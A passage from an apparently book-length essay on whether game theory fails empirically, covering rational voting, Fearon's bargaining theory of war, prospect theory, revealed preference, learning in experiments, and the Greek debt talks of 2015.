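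The same 1% would make a large difference in a national election. Suppose a voter thinks that the better candidate would be worth $100 to each of 20 million citizens. If she counts each stranger's dollar as one cent, she values the victory at $20 million. With a one in 1.2 million chance of changing the winner, her vote is worth almost $17 to her, so she should pay the $10 it costs to vote. In a country twice the size, her chance halves and the number of people who benefit doubles, so her vote is worth the same. *Altruism and Voting* develops a game-theoretic model of this kind, in which turnout remains substantial however large the electorate.

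Another reply keeps self-interest and changes what voters know. *A Theory of Voter Turnout* (Myatt, 2015) assumes that voters are uncertain how popular each candidate is. Its model predicts turnout above 50% among 75,000 people who would each vote for a one in 2,500 chance of changing the result. This is a good answer to the claim that rational turnout must be near zero, but only for a town or a small district. Someone whose vote costs $10 would vote at those odds only if the result were worth at least $25,000 to her, and the odds are much worse with millions of voters.

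Both replies depend on voters responding to the chance of a close result, and the evidence on that is mixed. Before the 2010 elections for American state governors, researchers showed voters polls that suggested either a close race or a clear lead. The polls changed voters' beliefs about the race but not their likelihood of voting. Voters also greatly overestimated the chance of a very close election, which might itself encourage voting. *What Makes Voters Turn Out* reports laboratory elections in which turnout was higher when people expected a close result. But people also voted more the larger the lead they expected for their own side, whereas voters who cared only about deciding the election would have voted less. This suggests that people like to vote for a winner.

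### Why rational states should not fight

Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, showed that expecting to gain more from a war than it will cost is not enough to explain why a government fights. Many scholars had long thought that this expectation made fighting rational, and that war was therefore easier to explain than voting. Fearon asked why the two sides don't agree in advance on what the war would probably give them, and save the cost of fighting it.

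Suppose that two states dispute something worth $100, that each has an even chance of winning a war for all of it, and that fighting costs each of them $20. War is worth $30 to each side (half of $100, less $20). Any division that gives both more than $30 is therefore better for both than war. If one state is stronger and would win 70% of the time, war is worth $50 to it and $10 to the other, and it should get between $50 and $90. In general, if state A wins with probability p, it should receive a share between

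p − c_A and p + c_B

where c_A and c_B are the costs of war to the two sides, as fractions of the prize. Fearon calls this interval the bargaining range. Its width is the sum of the two costs, so it exists whenever war is costly, however unequal the states are.

The argument assumes that there is some true probability of victory, that leaders don't prefer an even chance of getting everything to the certainty of getting half, and that they can divide whatever they are fighting over. A throne is hard to divide, but Fearon points out that states can pay each other money or link one issue to another. He mentions Mafia families who avoided wars by drawing lots for construction contracts. Robert Powell, another American political scientist, later argued that indivisible prizes don't explain war on their own. A lottery for the prize with the same odds as a war would leave both sides better off than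 fighting, so the difficulty is that the loser might not accept the result.

### Why they may fight anyway

One of Fearon's answers is private information. In the example of the equal states, suppose A makes a single demand, which B can accept or resist by fighting. A knows its own costs are $20 but doesn't know whether B's are $10 or $30. B will let A have up to $60 if its costs are $10, and up to $80 if they are $30. If A asks for $60, B always accepts. If A asks for $80, it gets either $80 or a war worth $30 to it. If there is a 70% chance that B's costs are high, asking for $80 gets A $65 on average (0.7 × 80 + 0.3 × 30), which is more than the certain $60. A rational A therefore asks for $80 and accepts a 30% risk of war.

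B could say its costs are low, but it would say the same if they were high, so A has no reason to believe it. On July 21, 1914, the Russian foreign minister told the German ambassador that Russia would not tolerate military measures against Serbia. The German foreign secretary had already predicted "some blustering in St. Petersburg", and the warning had little effect. To be believed, a state has to do something a bluffer would avoid, such as mobilising troops. Such actions can cause the war they were meant to prevent.

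States may also disagree about who would win. If both were certain of victory, each would value the war at $80, and no division of $100 could satisfy both. In 1904 Russian leaders believed they would easily beat Japan, while the Japanese chief of staff thought the chances were even. The Japanese knew more about both armies, but could not have convinced the Russians without revealing how they planned to win.

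Fearon's other main answer is that states may be unable to keep their promises, because nobody can enforce them. Suppose there is $100 to divide this year and another $100 next year, and whoever wins a war takes everything that remains. B would win 70% of the time this year but only 30% next year. As before, fighting costs each side $20.

- If B attacks now, it expects $120 (70% of $200, less $20) and A expects $40.
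- If B waits, it can expect only $10 next year, because that is what a war would then be worth to it and A need offer no more.
- Even if A gives B the whole $100 this year, B ends up with $110, so it attacks.

Both would be better off if A gave B $100 now and $30 next year, which would leave A with $70. But B knows that next year A will be strong enough to get away with paying only $10. So B attacks now, even if it doesn't expect A to attack, because it fears the peace it would have to accept later. Neither side has made a mistake or knows anything that the other doesn't. Fearon thinks the 1991 war over Kuwait was partly of this kind, because Iraq could have gained great power over oil prices without ever threatening to invade the United States.

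A large advantage from striking first can have a similar effect. If the attacker wins 75% of the time, each side can expect $55 from attacking, and they can't split $100 so that both get that much. Fearon doubts that this has often caused a war by itself. European leaders in 1914 thought that attacking gave a great advantage, but their countries had been at peace for years with the same weapons.

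### Testing the explanations

Fearon's examples show that his mechanisms could have operated, but historians can rarely exclude other causes. The Russians may have underestimated Japan because the Japanese kept secrets or because the Russians held them in contempt. The British, who had recently become Japan's allies and knew its army better, were less mistaken than other Europeans. This favours secrecy as the explanation but does not rule out contempt.

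Experiments can at least control who knows what. The ten-second bargaining game tested private information this way, and its results only partly supported the theory. In 2011, Dustin Tingley tested the commitment problem with people who repeatedly divided money while their bargaining strength changed. In most repeated games, a longer future makes cooperation easier because people can reward it later. In this game the theory predicts the opposite, because a player who is about to become weaker has more to lose from waiting. Tingley found that a higher chance of further rounds did lead to more wasteful conflict, as the theory predicts. But students who lose a few dollars are poor stand-ins for governments, and the experiment can't show how often the commitment problem causes real wars.

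Erik Gartzke objects in *War Is in the Error Term* that Fearon's conditions are necessary for war but not sufficient. Nearly all rivals have secrets and can break promises, yet most disputes end peacefully. In the example above, the same demand for $80 leads to war three times in ten, depending on a fact about B that A could not observe. Explaining why one dispute became a war and another did not is therefore much like explaining why a coin landed heads. The theory can still explain what makes wars more likely on average, as the turnout theory does for voting.

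Fearon also argues that two fully rational governments with the same information must reach the same estimate of who would win. If their analysts study the same evidence and disagree because war is complicated, that is bounded rationality, which Fearon calls "entirely plausible". The negotiators in the Texas lawsuit similarly read the same documents and predicted different awards. Where experts disagree for this reason, sharing secrets would not be enough to prevent a war.

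### Leaders who hate to lose

The main psychological alternative is prospect theory, which Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky published in 1979. People judge outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point, usually what they have now or think they should have. They feel losses more strongly than equal gains, which is called loss aversion. They tend to avoid risks when they expect gains and take risks when they hope to escape losses. In 1992 Tversky and Kahneman estimated that a typical person values a gain of x at x^0.88 and a loss of x at −2.25 · x^0.88.

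With these values, the effect on Fearon's bargain depends on the reference point. Suppose the two equal states have $50 each and both regard that as normal. Winning a war that costs each state $20 would be a gain of $30, and losing it would be a loss of $70. Because losses count for more than equal gains, each state would give up about $24 to avoid the war, compared with $20 for a state that considered only the average outcome, so peace is easier to reach.

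Now suppose that each side thinks the whole $100 belongs to it, so any compromise is a loss. War then offers an even chance of losing only the $20 it costs, and each side demands at least $32 to stay at peace, only slightly more than the $30 before. But if war cost only $2, each would insist on about $52, and no agreement could satisfy both. Loss aversion plays no part, because every outcome counts as a loss. The states hold out for more because people will gamble to escape a loss. On these figures, that can eliminate the bargaining range only when war costs each side less than about 4% of the prize. The threshold would be higher for leaders who were more willing to gamble.

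Jack Levy, who brought prospect theory into the study of war, argued that a dispute over lost territory is especially dangerous because the state that took the land soon regards it as its own, while the state that lost it still judges any outcome against the old border. Both sides therefore see any settlement as a loss. Rose McDermott applied the theory to President Jimmy Carter's attempt to rescue the American hostages in Iran in April 1980. Carter had been losing support at home and prestige abroad, and he chose a very risky military operation, which failed and in which eight servicemen died.

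The reference point is hard to identify before the decision. A historian who knows that Carter gambled can easily find a loss he was trying to recover, and could as easily find a gain he was protecting if he had been cautious. This objection to the psychological explanation is close to Green and Shapiro's complaint about the sense of duty. Carter could also have been right to gamble by ordinary calculation, if he thought that waiting would be worse.

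Emilie Hafner-Burton, Stephan Haggard, David Lake and David Victor proposed a broader programme in 2017. They wanted researchers to measure how leaders differ in their preferences, beliefs and ways of deciding, and to build those differences into theories of international politics, instead of looking for one bias that everybody shares. The experiments on diplomats' patience and demands are work of this kind. Powell described the choice between such research and rational models as a bet on which will prove more useful. The programme's hardest task is to explain how states behave from how individuals behave. A rash leader may have cautious advisers, and an opponent who knows the leader is rash may offer more. As in the market entry game, other people's reactions can cancel or magnify an individual's error.

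### States that are rational in a weaker sense

John Mearsheimer and Sebastian Rosato rejected both sides' definition of rationality in *How States Think* (2023). They think it is a mistake to ask whether leaders maximise expected utility, because nobody can know the probabilities in foreign policy. They call a state rational if its policy rests on a credible theory of how the world works and results from genuine deliberation among its leaders. By this standard they count most decisions as rational, including Japan's attack on the United States in 1941 and Russia's invasion of Ukraine in 2022, but not the American invasion of Iraq in 2003.

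This standard is closer to Simon's procedural rationality than to anything in Fearon's model, since it concerns how leaders decided and allows them to be badly wrong. Meeting it therefore doesn't make them rational in the strict economic sense, which assumes correct beliefs. A government may hold a respectable theory, debate it thoroughly and still overestimate its army. Deliberation on both sides also doesn't explain why they failed to reach a bargain that both would have preferred to war. The standard is hard to apply consistently too, because much depends on which theories the analyst finds credible. People who think that Russia's leaders acted on a false picture of Ukraine can reasonably disagree with the verdict.

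## Does a failed prediction refute game theory?

Responders turn down money, millions of people vote, and governments fight wars that leave both sides worse off than a settlement would. Whether any of this counts against game theory depends on what the theory is for, and game theorists disagree about that.

A failed prediction cannot refute the mathematics of game theory. The ten-cent offer follows from a proof about two imaginary players, which no experiment can overturn. Duncan Luce and Howard Raiffa, who introduced many social scientists to game theory in 1957, called the theory "(conditionally) normative" because it describes how people should behave if they want to achieve certain ends. Colman (2003), in *Cooperation, psychological game theory, and limitations of rationality in social interaction*, points out that nobody can test a purely normative theory by watching what people do.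 To get a prediction, we need what he calls a bridging hypothesis, that people try to do the best for themselves in whatever circumstances they face.

A prediction about real bargainers therefore combines the mathematics, the bridging hypothesis and the payoffs a researcher has assumed. If the prediction fails, either the hypothesis or the payoffs must be wrong. Defenders of the theory usually blame the payoffs. They are often right, but without some limit this defence would protect the theory from any evidence.

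### Can any choice contradict the theory?

Suppose Ben refuses $2, and a defender explains that he must have preferred nothing to $2. If Ben had taken the money, the same defender could have said that he preferred the $2. A politician who gives most of the money to a supporter of her own party must value loyalty, and one who splits it equally must value fairness. The argument behind these explanations has three premises:

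- If a person chooses one thing when she could have had another, she prefers it. Economists call this revealed preference.
- Utility is a number that ranks things by how much a person prefers them.
- A rational person chooses the thing with the most utility.

It follows that everybody is rational, whatever they do. The definition of utility is a harmless convention. The claim that people choose what they prefer would be a real claim about human beings if we could learn their preferences without looking at their choices, but under revealed preference we infer them from the very choices we want to explain.

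Someone who accepts revealed preference can still find that a person's choices are inconsistent, but only by observing more than one. Decision theorists require that a person who prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C, and that adding another option doesn't reverse her ranking of A and B. Colman notes that people in experiments often violate both conditions. In the ultimatum game, responders refused an 8:2 division much more often when the proposer could have offered 5:5 than when she had no alternative. A responder who cares only about how much each player gets can't prefer 8:2 to both getting nothing in one case and have the opposite preference in the other.

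A defender can reply that receiving two points from someone who could have given five is a different outcome from receiving two points that nobody chose. The reply is reasonable here, and Rabin's model of kindness builds on the same idea. But if every change of circumstances creates a new outcome, no two choices ever involve the same outcomes, so the consistency conditions rule out nothing. Utility can include fairness, spite or party loyalty without making the theory empty, unless theorists can add a new motive after each result.

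Researchers can also drop revealed preference and ask people what they want, as Healy did. In another of Healy's games, two players gain only if they coordinate, but each prefers a different way of doing so. Many players insisted on their own favourite although they were almost certain that the other would insist too, and although giving way would have been better by their own valuations. When they moved second and could see the other's choice, they nearly always gave way. So their choices in the original game contradicted the theory even when it was applied to the preferences they had stated. Healy also found that players who behaved irrationally in one game were no more likely to do so in another, which makes it hard to attribute the mistakes to a fixed group of poor reasoners.

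### Fixing preferences in one game and predicting another

An easier test is to estimate a person's preferences from one game and hold them fixed for the next. Suppose a responder refuses anything under a third of the money. In Fehr and Schmidt's formula, her α is then 1. She next plays a game in which she has $4, another player has $8, and she can pay $1 to destroy some of his money. With an α of 1, she should pay if this costs him at least $2. If she pays to destroy $1.50, or refuses to pay to destroy $3, the formula is wrong about her. Had α not been fixed beforehand, a different value could have explained either choice.

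The same idea separates a sound repair from an ad hoc one. Güth and Kliemt (2004), in *Perfect or Bounded Rationality?*, accept that theorists may add motives to the utility function as long as those motives apply to more than the result that prompted them. They grant that dislike of inequality passes this test, but they doubt that it is the true motive. They argue that, without separate evidence for this dislike, using it to explain equal outcomes is like saying that opium makes people sleepy because it has the power to cause sleep.

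They also describe a game that Fehr and Schmidt's formula predicts badly. Two people do a job together, and one of them divides the pay. The divider typically splits it in proportion to the work, so someone who did 70% of a $10 job keeps about $7. The formula predicts that he will keep either everything or half, which is also why it failed to predict the dictators' small gifts. He seems to care about what he has earned, and the formula has no term for that.

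Blanco, Engelmann and Normann ran the four-game test of this kind, in which the model predicted groups much better than individuals. Levine describes a larger test in *Theory and Long Term Play in Experimental Economics*, a set of 2025 slides, taking the parameters from what people give in dictator games and how they choose between gambles, then predicting 29 versions of nine games. In the main model, a third of players are selfish, a third choose more or less at random, and a third try to bring about the equilibrium that is best for everyone, but will sacrifice no more than a dollar in total. Levine judges that Fehr and Schmidt's model also does a credible job of predicting offers and effort in games about incentives.

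A theorist who uses one game to predict behavior in another, and gets it wrong, can still say that people's preferences differ between the two. But that means admitting that the first game reveals little about the second, and so giving up the claim to predict.

### Behaving as if rational

The economist Milton Friedman argued in 1953 that we should judge a theory by its predictions, not by the realism of its assumptions. We could predict an expert billiard player's shots by assuming that he solves the equations of motion, even though he doesn't. Players who miss too often don't become experts. Similarly, firms that stray too far from the most profitable choice may go out of business, and the survivors will look as if they had calculated it.

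Güth and Kliemt trace the argument back to Joseph Schumpeter, who wrote early in the 20th century that a peasant sells his calf as cunningly as a stockbroker sells his shares. Schumpeter added that this holds only where countless precedents have shaped people's conduct. Peasants have sold calves for centuries, but few governments have much practice in deciding whether to go to war. Güth and Kliemt also object that if people do behave as if they were maximising, this is remarkable and needs explaining. Until we know why people behave this way, we can't tell in which situations they won't.

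The argument also has trouble meeting its own standard, which is accurate prediction. In *The Mythology of Game Theory*, McCubbins, Turner and Weller concede that false assumptions may not matter to someone who only wants predictions, but reply that Nash equilibrium doesn't predict well either. In the 2,416 games that Zhu and colleagues studied, its typical error was larger than that of random guessing. By Friedman's standard, a noisy level-k model is the better theory for those games. Players don't compute the exponentials in its formula, but Friedman's argument allows for that, since his billiard player doesn't compute the physics of his shots either.

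### When people have time to learn

Ken Binmore, one of the economists behind the two-round game over 100 pence, expects equilibrium play only when the problem is fairly simple, the incentives are adequate and people have had enough time for trial and error. On this view, a first attempt at an unfamiliar game is very little evidence against game theory. *Is Behavioural Economics doomed?* similarly defines Nash equilibrium as the situation in which players have nothing more to learn.

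The book's best example is rush-hour traffic. Each commuter wants the fastest route, which depends on the routes everyone else takes, and no computer could calculate the equilibrium for a large city. But if a side street were quicker, experienced drivers would start using it until it was no quicker than the main road. For years Levine tried side streets on the way through Los Angeles and never saved any time.

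Commuters can try another route tomorrow and see how long it takes, but in many games players never find out what they have missed. In a game called best shot, two players contribute to a common project one after the other, and only the larger contribution counts. If one puts in $3.28 and the other nothing, both get $3.70, so the contributor gains 42 cents and the other gains $3.70. By backward induction, the first player should contribute nothing and leave the second to pay. *Is Behavioural Economics doomed?* reports an experiment in which Vesna Prasnikar and Alvin Roth had people play the game ten times. When players knew that both had the same payoffs, first movers contributed nothing in the last eight rounds. When players knew only their own payoffs, most games still ended with one person paying $3.28, but in more than half of these it was the first mover. A first mover who always pays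 never discovers that the second would have paid if the first had contributed nothing.

Learning may also never settle down. *Evolution and the Low Road to Nash* gives the example of side-blotched lizards, whose males come in three types. Orange males dominate blue ones, blue males outcompete yellow ones by cooperating, and yellow males sneak past orange ones. When one type is common, another does well, so the proportions keep rotating.

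Binmore's conditions could become another excuse for every failure, because a defender can always ask for more practice or more money. Experimenters have therefore varied the conditions, and Samuelson (2005), in *Economic Theory and Experimental Economics*, lists ultimatum games with larger sums, more experienced players, greater anonymity and different kinds of opponents. Players who had 100 rounds to learn settled on equal shares, which is one Nash equilibrium of the game but not the one that backward induction selects. In slides from 2025, Levine considers only long-run play, where Binmore's claim should be strongest, and still concludes that Nash equilibrium does poorly in a wide variety of experiments.

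### How much money do players lose?

We can also judge the theory by how much more money each player could have earned, given what everyone else did. In a Nash equilibrium, that amount is zero. In *Measuring Players' Losses in Experimental Games*, Fudenberg and Levine (1997) examined three experiments with stakes of $2 to $30 and found average losses of only $0.03 to $0.64 per player. They took into account that a choice may be the best one given what a player knows, even if it isn't the best against what others would really do.

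For the ultimatum game over $10, *Is Behavioural Economics doomed?* puts the loss at $0.99 per player per game. Most of it came from proposers who misjudged the chance of a refusal, rather than from responders who turned down money. A proposer who always offers $5 never learns whether $4.75 would have been accepted. The book concludes that the theory fails by much less than a comparison of a $5.00 offer with a prediction of $0.05 suggests.

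But comparing the 99 cents with $10 makes it look too small, because two players share the $10 and can't earn more than $5 each on average. The 99 cents is about a fifth of that.

Small losses can also go with large errors in prediction, because several very different choices may pay almost the same. The book describes a version of matching pennies, by Jacob Goeree and Charles Holt, with these payoffs:

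| | Column plays Left | Column plays Right |
|---|---|---|
| Row plays Top | 320 for Row, 40 for Column | 40 for Row, 80 for Column |
| Row plays Bottom | 40 for Row, 80 for Column | 80 for Row, 40 for Column |

In equilibrium, Row plays Top half of the time and Column plays Left 12.5% of the time. In the experiment, where people played only once, 96% of Row players chose Top and 16% of Column players chose Left. The prediction for Row was wrong by 46 percentage points. But against these Column players, Top earned 84.8 on average (0.16 × 320 + 0.84 × 40) and Bottom earned 73.6. A Row player who tossed a coin, as the equilibrium requires, would have earned 79.2, only 7% less than one who always chose Top. The equilibrium therefore predicted Row's choices badly, even though a Row player who followed it would have lost little money.

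This is why the book faults approximate equilibrium for permitting too many outcomes. If players may lose up to 99 cents, the theory allows half of the offers in an ultimatum game to be $5.00, but it also allows every offer to be a nickel. It permits a wide range of outcomes in national elections too, since someone who votes when she shouldn't loses only the cost of the trip. With nine competing bidders, the range is narrow, and the theory is accurate and useful. Fudenberg and Levine found a narrow range in one of their three experiments.

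### Advice against real opponents

Raiffa later taught negotiation and saw a problem with using game theory to give advice. Its recommendations for each side assume that both are rational, but an adviser usually works for only one side, and the other may not follow the theory. Raiffa therefore recommended an asymmetric approach, in which the adviser describes the other party as realistically as possible and then works out the client's best response.

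The equilibrium move can be poor advice by this standard. The ten-cent offer earns a proposer about 20 cents a game, against $5 for an equal split. McKelvey and Palfrey's centipede game is a less obvious case (figures from *Is Behavioural Economics doomed?*). In the four-turn version, a first player who reaches turn 3 can take $1.60. By backward induction, he should take it, because a selfish opponent would take the money on turn 4 and leave him 80 cents. But 18% of the opponents who reached turn 4 passed, which gave him $6.40. Passing on turn 3 was worth about $1.81 on average (0.18 × 6.40 + 0.82 × 0.80). A selfish player therefore earned less on average by stopping too early, although people in this game are often criticised for not stopping at once.

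Camerer (1997) argues in *Progress in Behavioral Game Theory* that a better account of behaviour also improves advice, because someone who wants to play rationally has to know how others are likely to play. Governments have used game theory in this way to sell radio frequencies. The economists who designed the auctions first tested them in laboratories. They chose several rounds of open bidding over a single sealed bid because open bidding let companies learn from one another and correct mistakes.

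Raiffa's approach is only as good as its description of the opponent. Passing early would probably have lost money against the grandmasters in Palacios-Huerta and Volij's experiment, who all took the pot at the first chance. An adviser who knows little about the other side may do better to recommend the equilibrium strategy, which at least protects a client in games of pure conflict like ordinary matching pennies. Advice can also change the behaviour it is based on. Güth and Kliemt imagine an observer who can foresee both players' choices and tells each what the other will do. To be right, she has to foresee how the players will respond to what she tells them.

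### Stories, and a finance minister

Ariel Rubinstein, an Israeli economist who built one of the standard models of bargaining, thinks game theory can't do either job. He compares its models to fables. A fable can teach us something about life without predicting what will happen, and a model can make us notice a consideration we had overlooked. Fearon's argument about war, for example, didn't forecast any war, but it led scholars to ask why the two sides hadn't settled.

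The economist John Quiggin, writing as John Q (2005), gives a reason in *What's wrong with game theory* to think that stories are often all we can get. The rules of chess or an auction list the possible moves. Most situations in life have no such rules, so the theorist has to decide what the players can do, and the equilibrium depends on that decision. In the experiments on committees, for instance, the first mover's predicted share was 60% under one set of rules and 33% under another.

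A commenter on Quiggin's post defends the stories by comparing game theory to double-entry bookkeeping, since the conclusions have to agree with the premises. This consistency is an advantage over loose talk about strategy, but it doesn't show which story fits a given case, and people usually choose one after they know how the case ended. In another comment, Chris Bertram mentions a sociologist friend who sees prisoner's dilemmas everywhere, even where people happily cooperate, though a situation in which people prefer to cooperate isn't a prisoner's dilemma.

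The Greek debt crisis shows how this goes wrong. In early 2015 Greece's new finance minister was Yanis Varoufakis, an economist who had written books on game theory, and commentators assumed that he was using it against the country's creditors. Varoufakis (2015) denied this in *No Time for Games in Europe*, published in the New York Times on February 16, and wrote that his training had convinced him that it would be "pure folly" to treat the talks as a game of bluffs. In *Why Greece's finance minister denies that he's a game theorist*, the political scientist Henry Farrell quotes his reason, which was that game theory "takes for granted the players' motives". Varoufakis wanted the talks to create new motives, so that the governments would stop thinking as creditors and debtors.

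Many commentators immediately took the denial for a clever move, as openDemocracy reported. In *Greek negotiations*, Gligorov (2015) tried to work out which game the two sides were playing. Nobody knew the payoffs, so he inferred them from what the players did. One possibility was that Greece would do best if it stood firm and the creditors gave way, and worst if both stood firm. Game theorists call this chicken, after the contest in which two drivers speed towards each other and the one who swerves loses. A driver who seems unable to calculate has an advantage, because his opponent can't count on threats to make him swerve. A minister who denies that he is playing might gain in the same way.

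But an honest minister and a bluffing one would both have written that article, so the creditors couldn't tell from it which kind they faced. The payoffs were no easier to determine. In July Greek voters rejected the creditors' terms, Varoufakis resigned the next day, and a week later the government accepted a new programme with strict conditions. Someone who infers payoffs from moves will conclude that Greece feared a clash more than it had admitted, but would have concluded that it feared one less if it had stood firm. Somebody would have had to write down the payoffs in February to test either conclusion.

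Varoufakis had a point about motives. Game theorists can include any motive in the payoffs, but the standard theory doesn't explain how a conversation changes what people want. Laboratory bargainers who talked face to face came close to sharing all the possible gains, though they didn't have to answer to voters.

### Repair or replacement

Colman thinks the problem is more basic than motives. Suppose two people each choose High or Low without talking, and both get $10 if they both choose High, $1 if they both choose Low, and nothing otherwise. Everyone would choose High. But under the standard assumptions, High is the best choice only if the other person chooses it, and she has a reason to do so only if she expects the same of her partner. Both matching outcomes are equilibria, and the reasoning is circular and never favours High. Colman also sees a contradiction in backward induction. To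 show that a rational player takes the money at once in the centipede game, we have to ask what the other player would do if he passed. But passing would show her that he isn't the player the theory assumes, so she could no longer use the theory to predict him.

He concludes that we need a "psychological game theory" with different assumptions about reasoning. In one proposal, people ask what "we" should do instead of what "I" should do, so both choose High. A smaller change to game theory also works here. A level-1 player expects $5 from High and 50 cents from Low, so she chooses High, as does everyone who reasons further.

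McCubbins and colleagues reject such repairs because they think people have no stable way of playing. They gave 180 people a series of related games. In the trust game, one player could send money to a second, the experimenters tripled it, and the second could send some back. In the other games, players decided how much to give away. Selfish players would give nothing in any of the games. Fewer than 27% of the participants gave nothing every time, and fewer than 15% gave something every time.

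Some of this inconsistency is only apparent. In one of the giving games the experimenters quadrupled the gift, and in another they passed it on unchanged. Someone who values a stranger's dollar at 30 cents should give in the first game, where each dollar she gives is worth $1.20 to her, and keep her money in the second. Nine participants gave money only when it was quadrupled, as such a person might.

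Another of their results is harder to explain. Ten people could each put $5 into a pot. If all ten did, each received $15; otherwise, the contributors lost their money. Of the participants who chose before guessing how many others would contribute, 25% contributed, compared with 43% of those who guessed first. The payoffs and the information were the same, so a theory in which people already have beliefs and act on them predicts no difference.

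McCubbins and colleagues acknowledge that they have no replacement to offer. Camerer would instead keep the framework and fix it piece by piece. Researchers start with a game in which the standard theory makes a bold prediction, look for plausible explanations when people depart from it, and build those into the formal theory. He compares this to taking an engine apart and replacing the broken parts in the hope that it will run better. Güth and Kliemt doubt that the pieces will ever fit together into one theory. They write that theories of bounded rationality usually cover a narrow range of situations, and that the rational alternative looks unified because its models share a language, while its explanations depend on assumptions that change from case to case.
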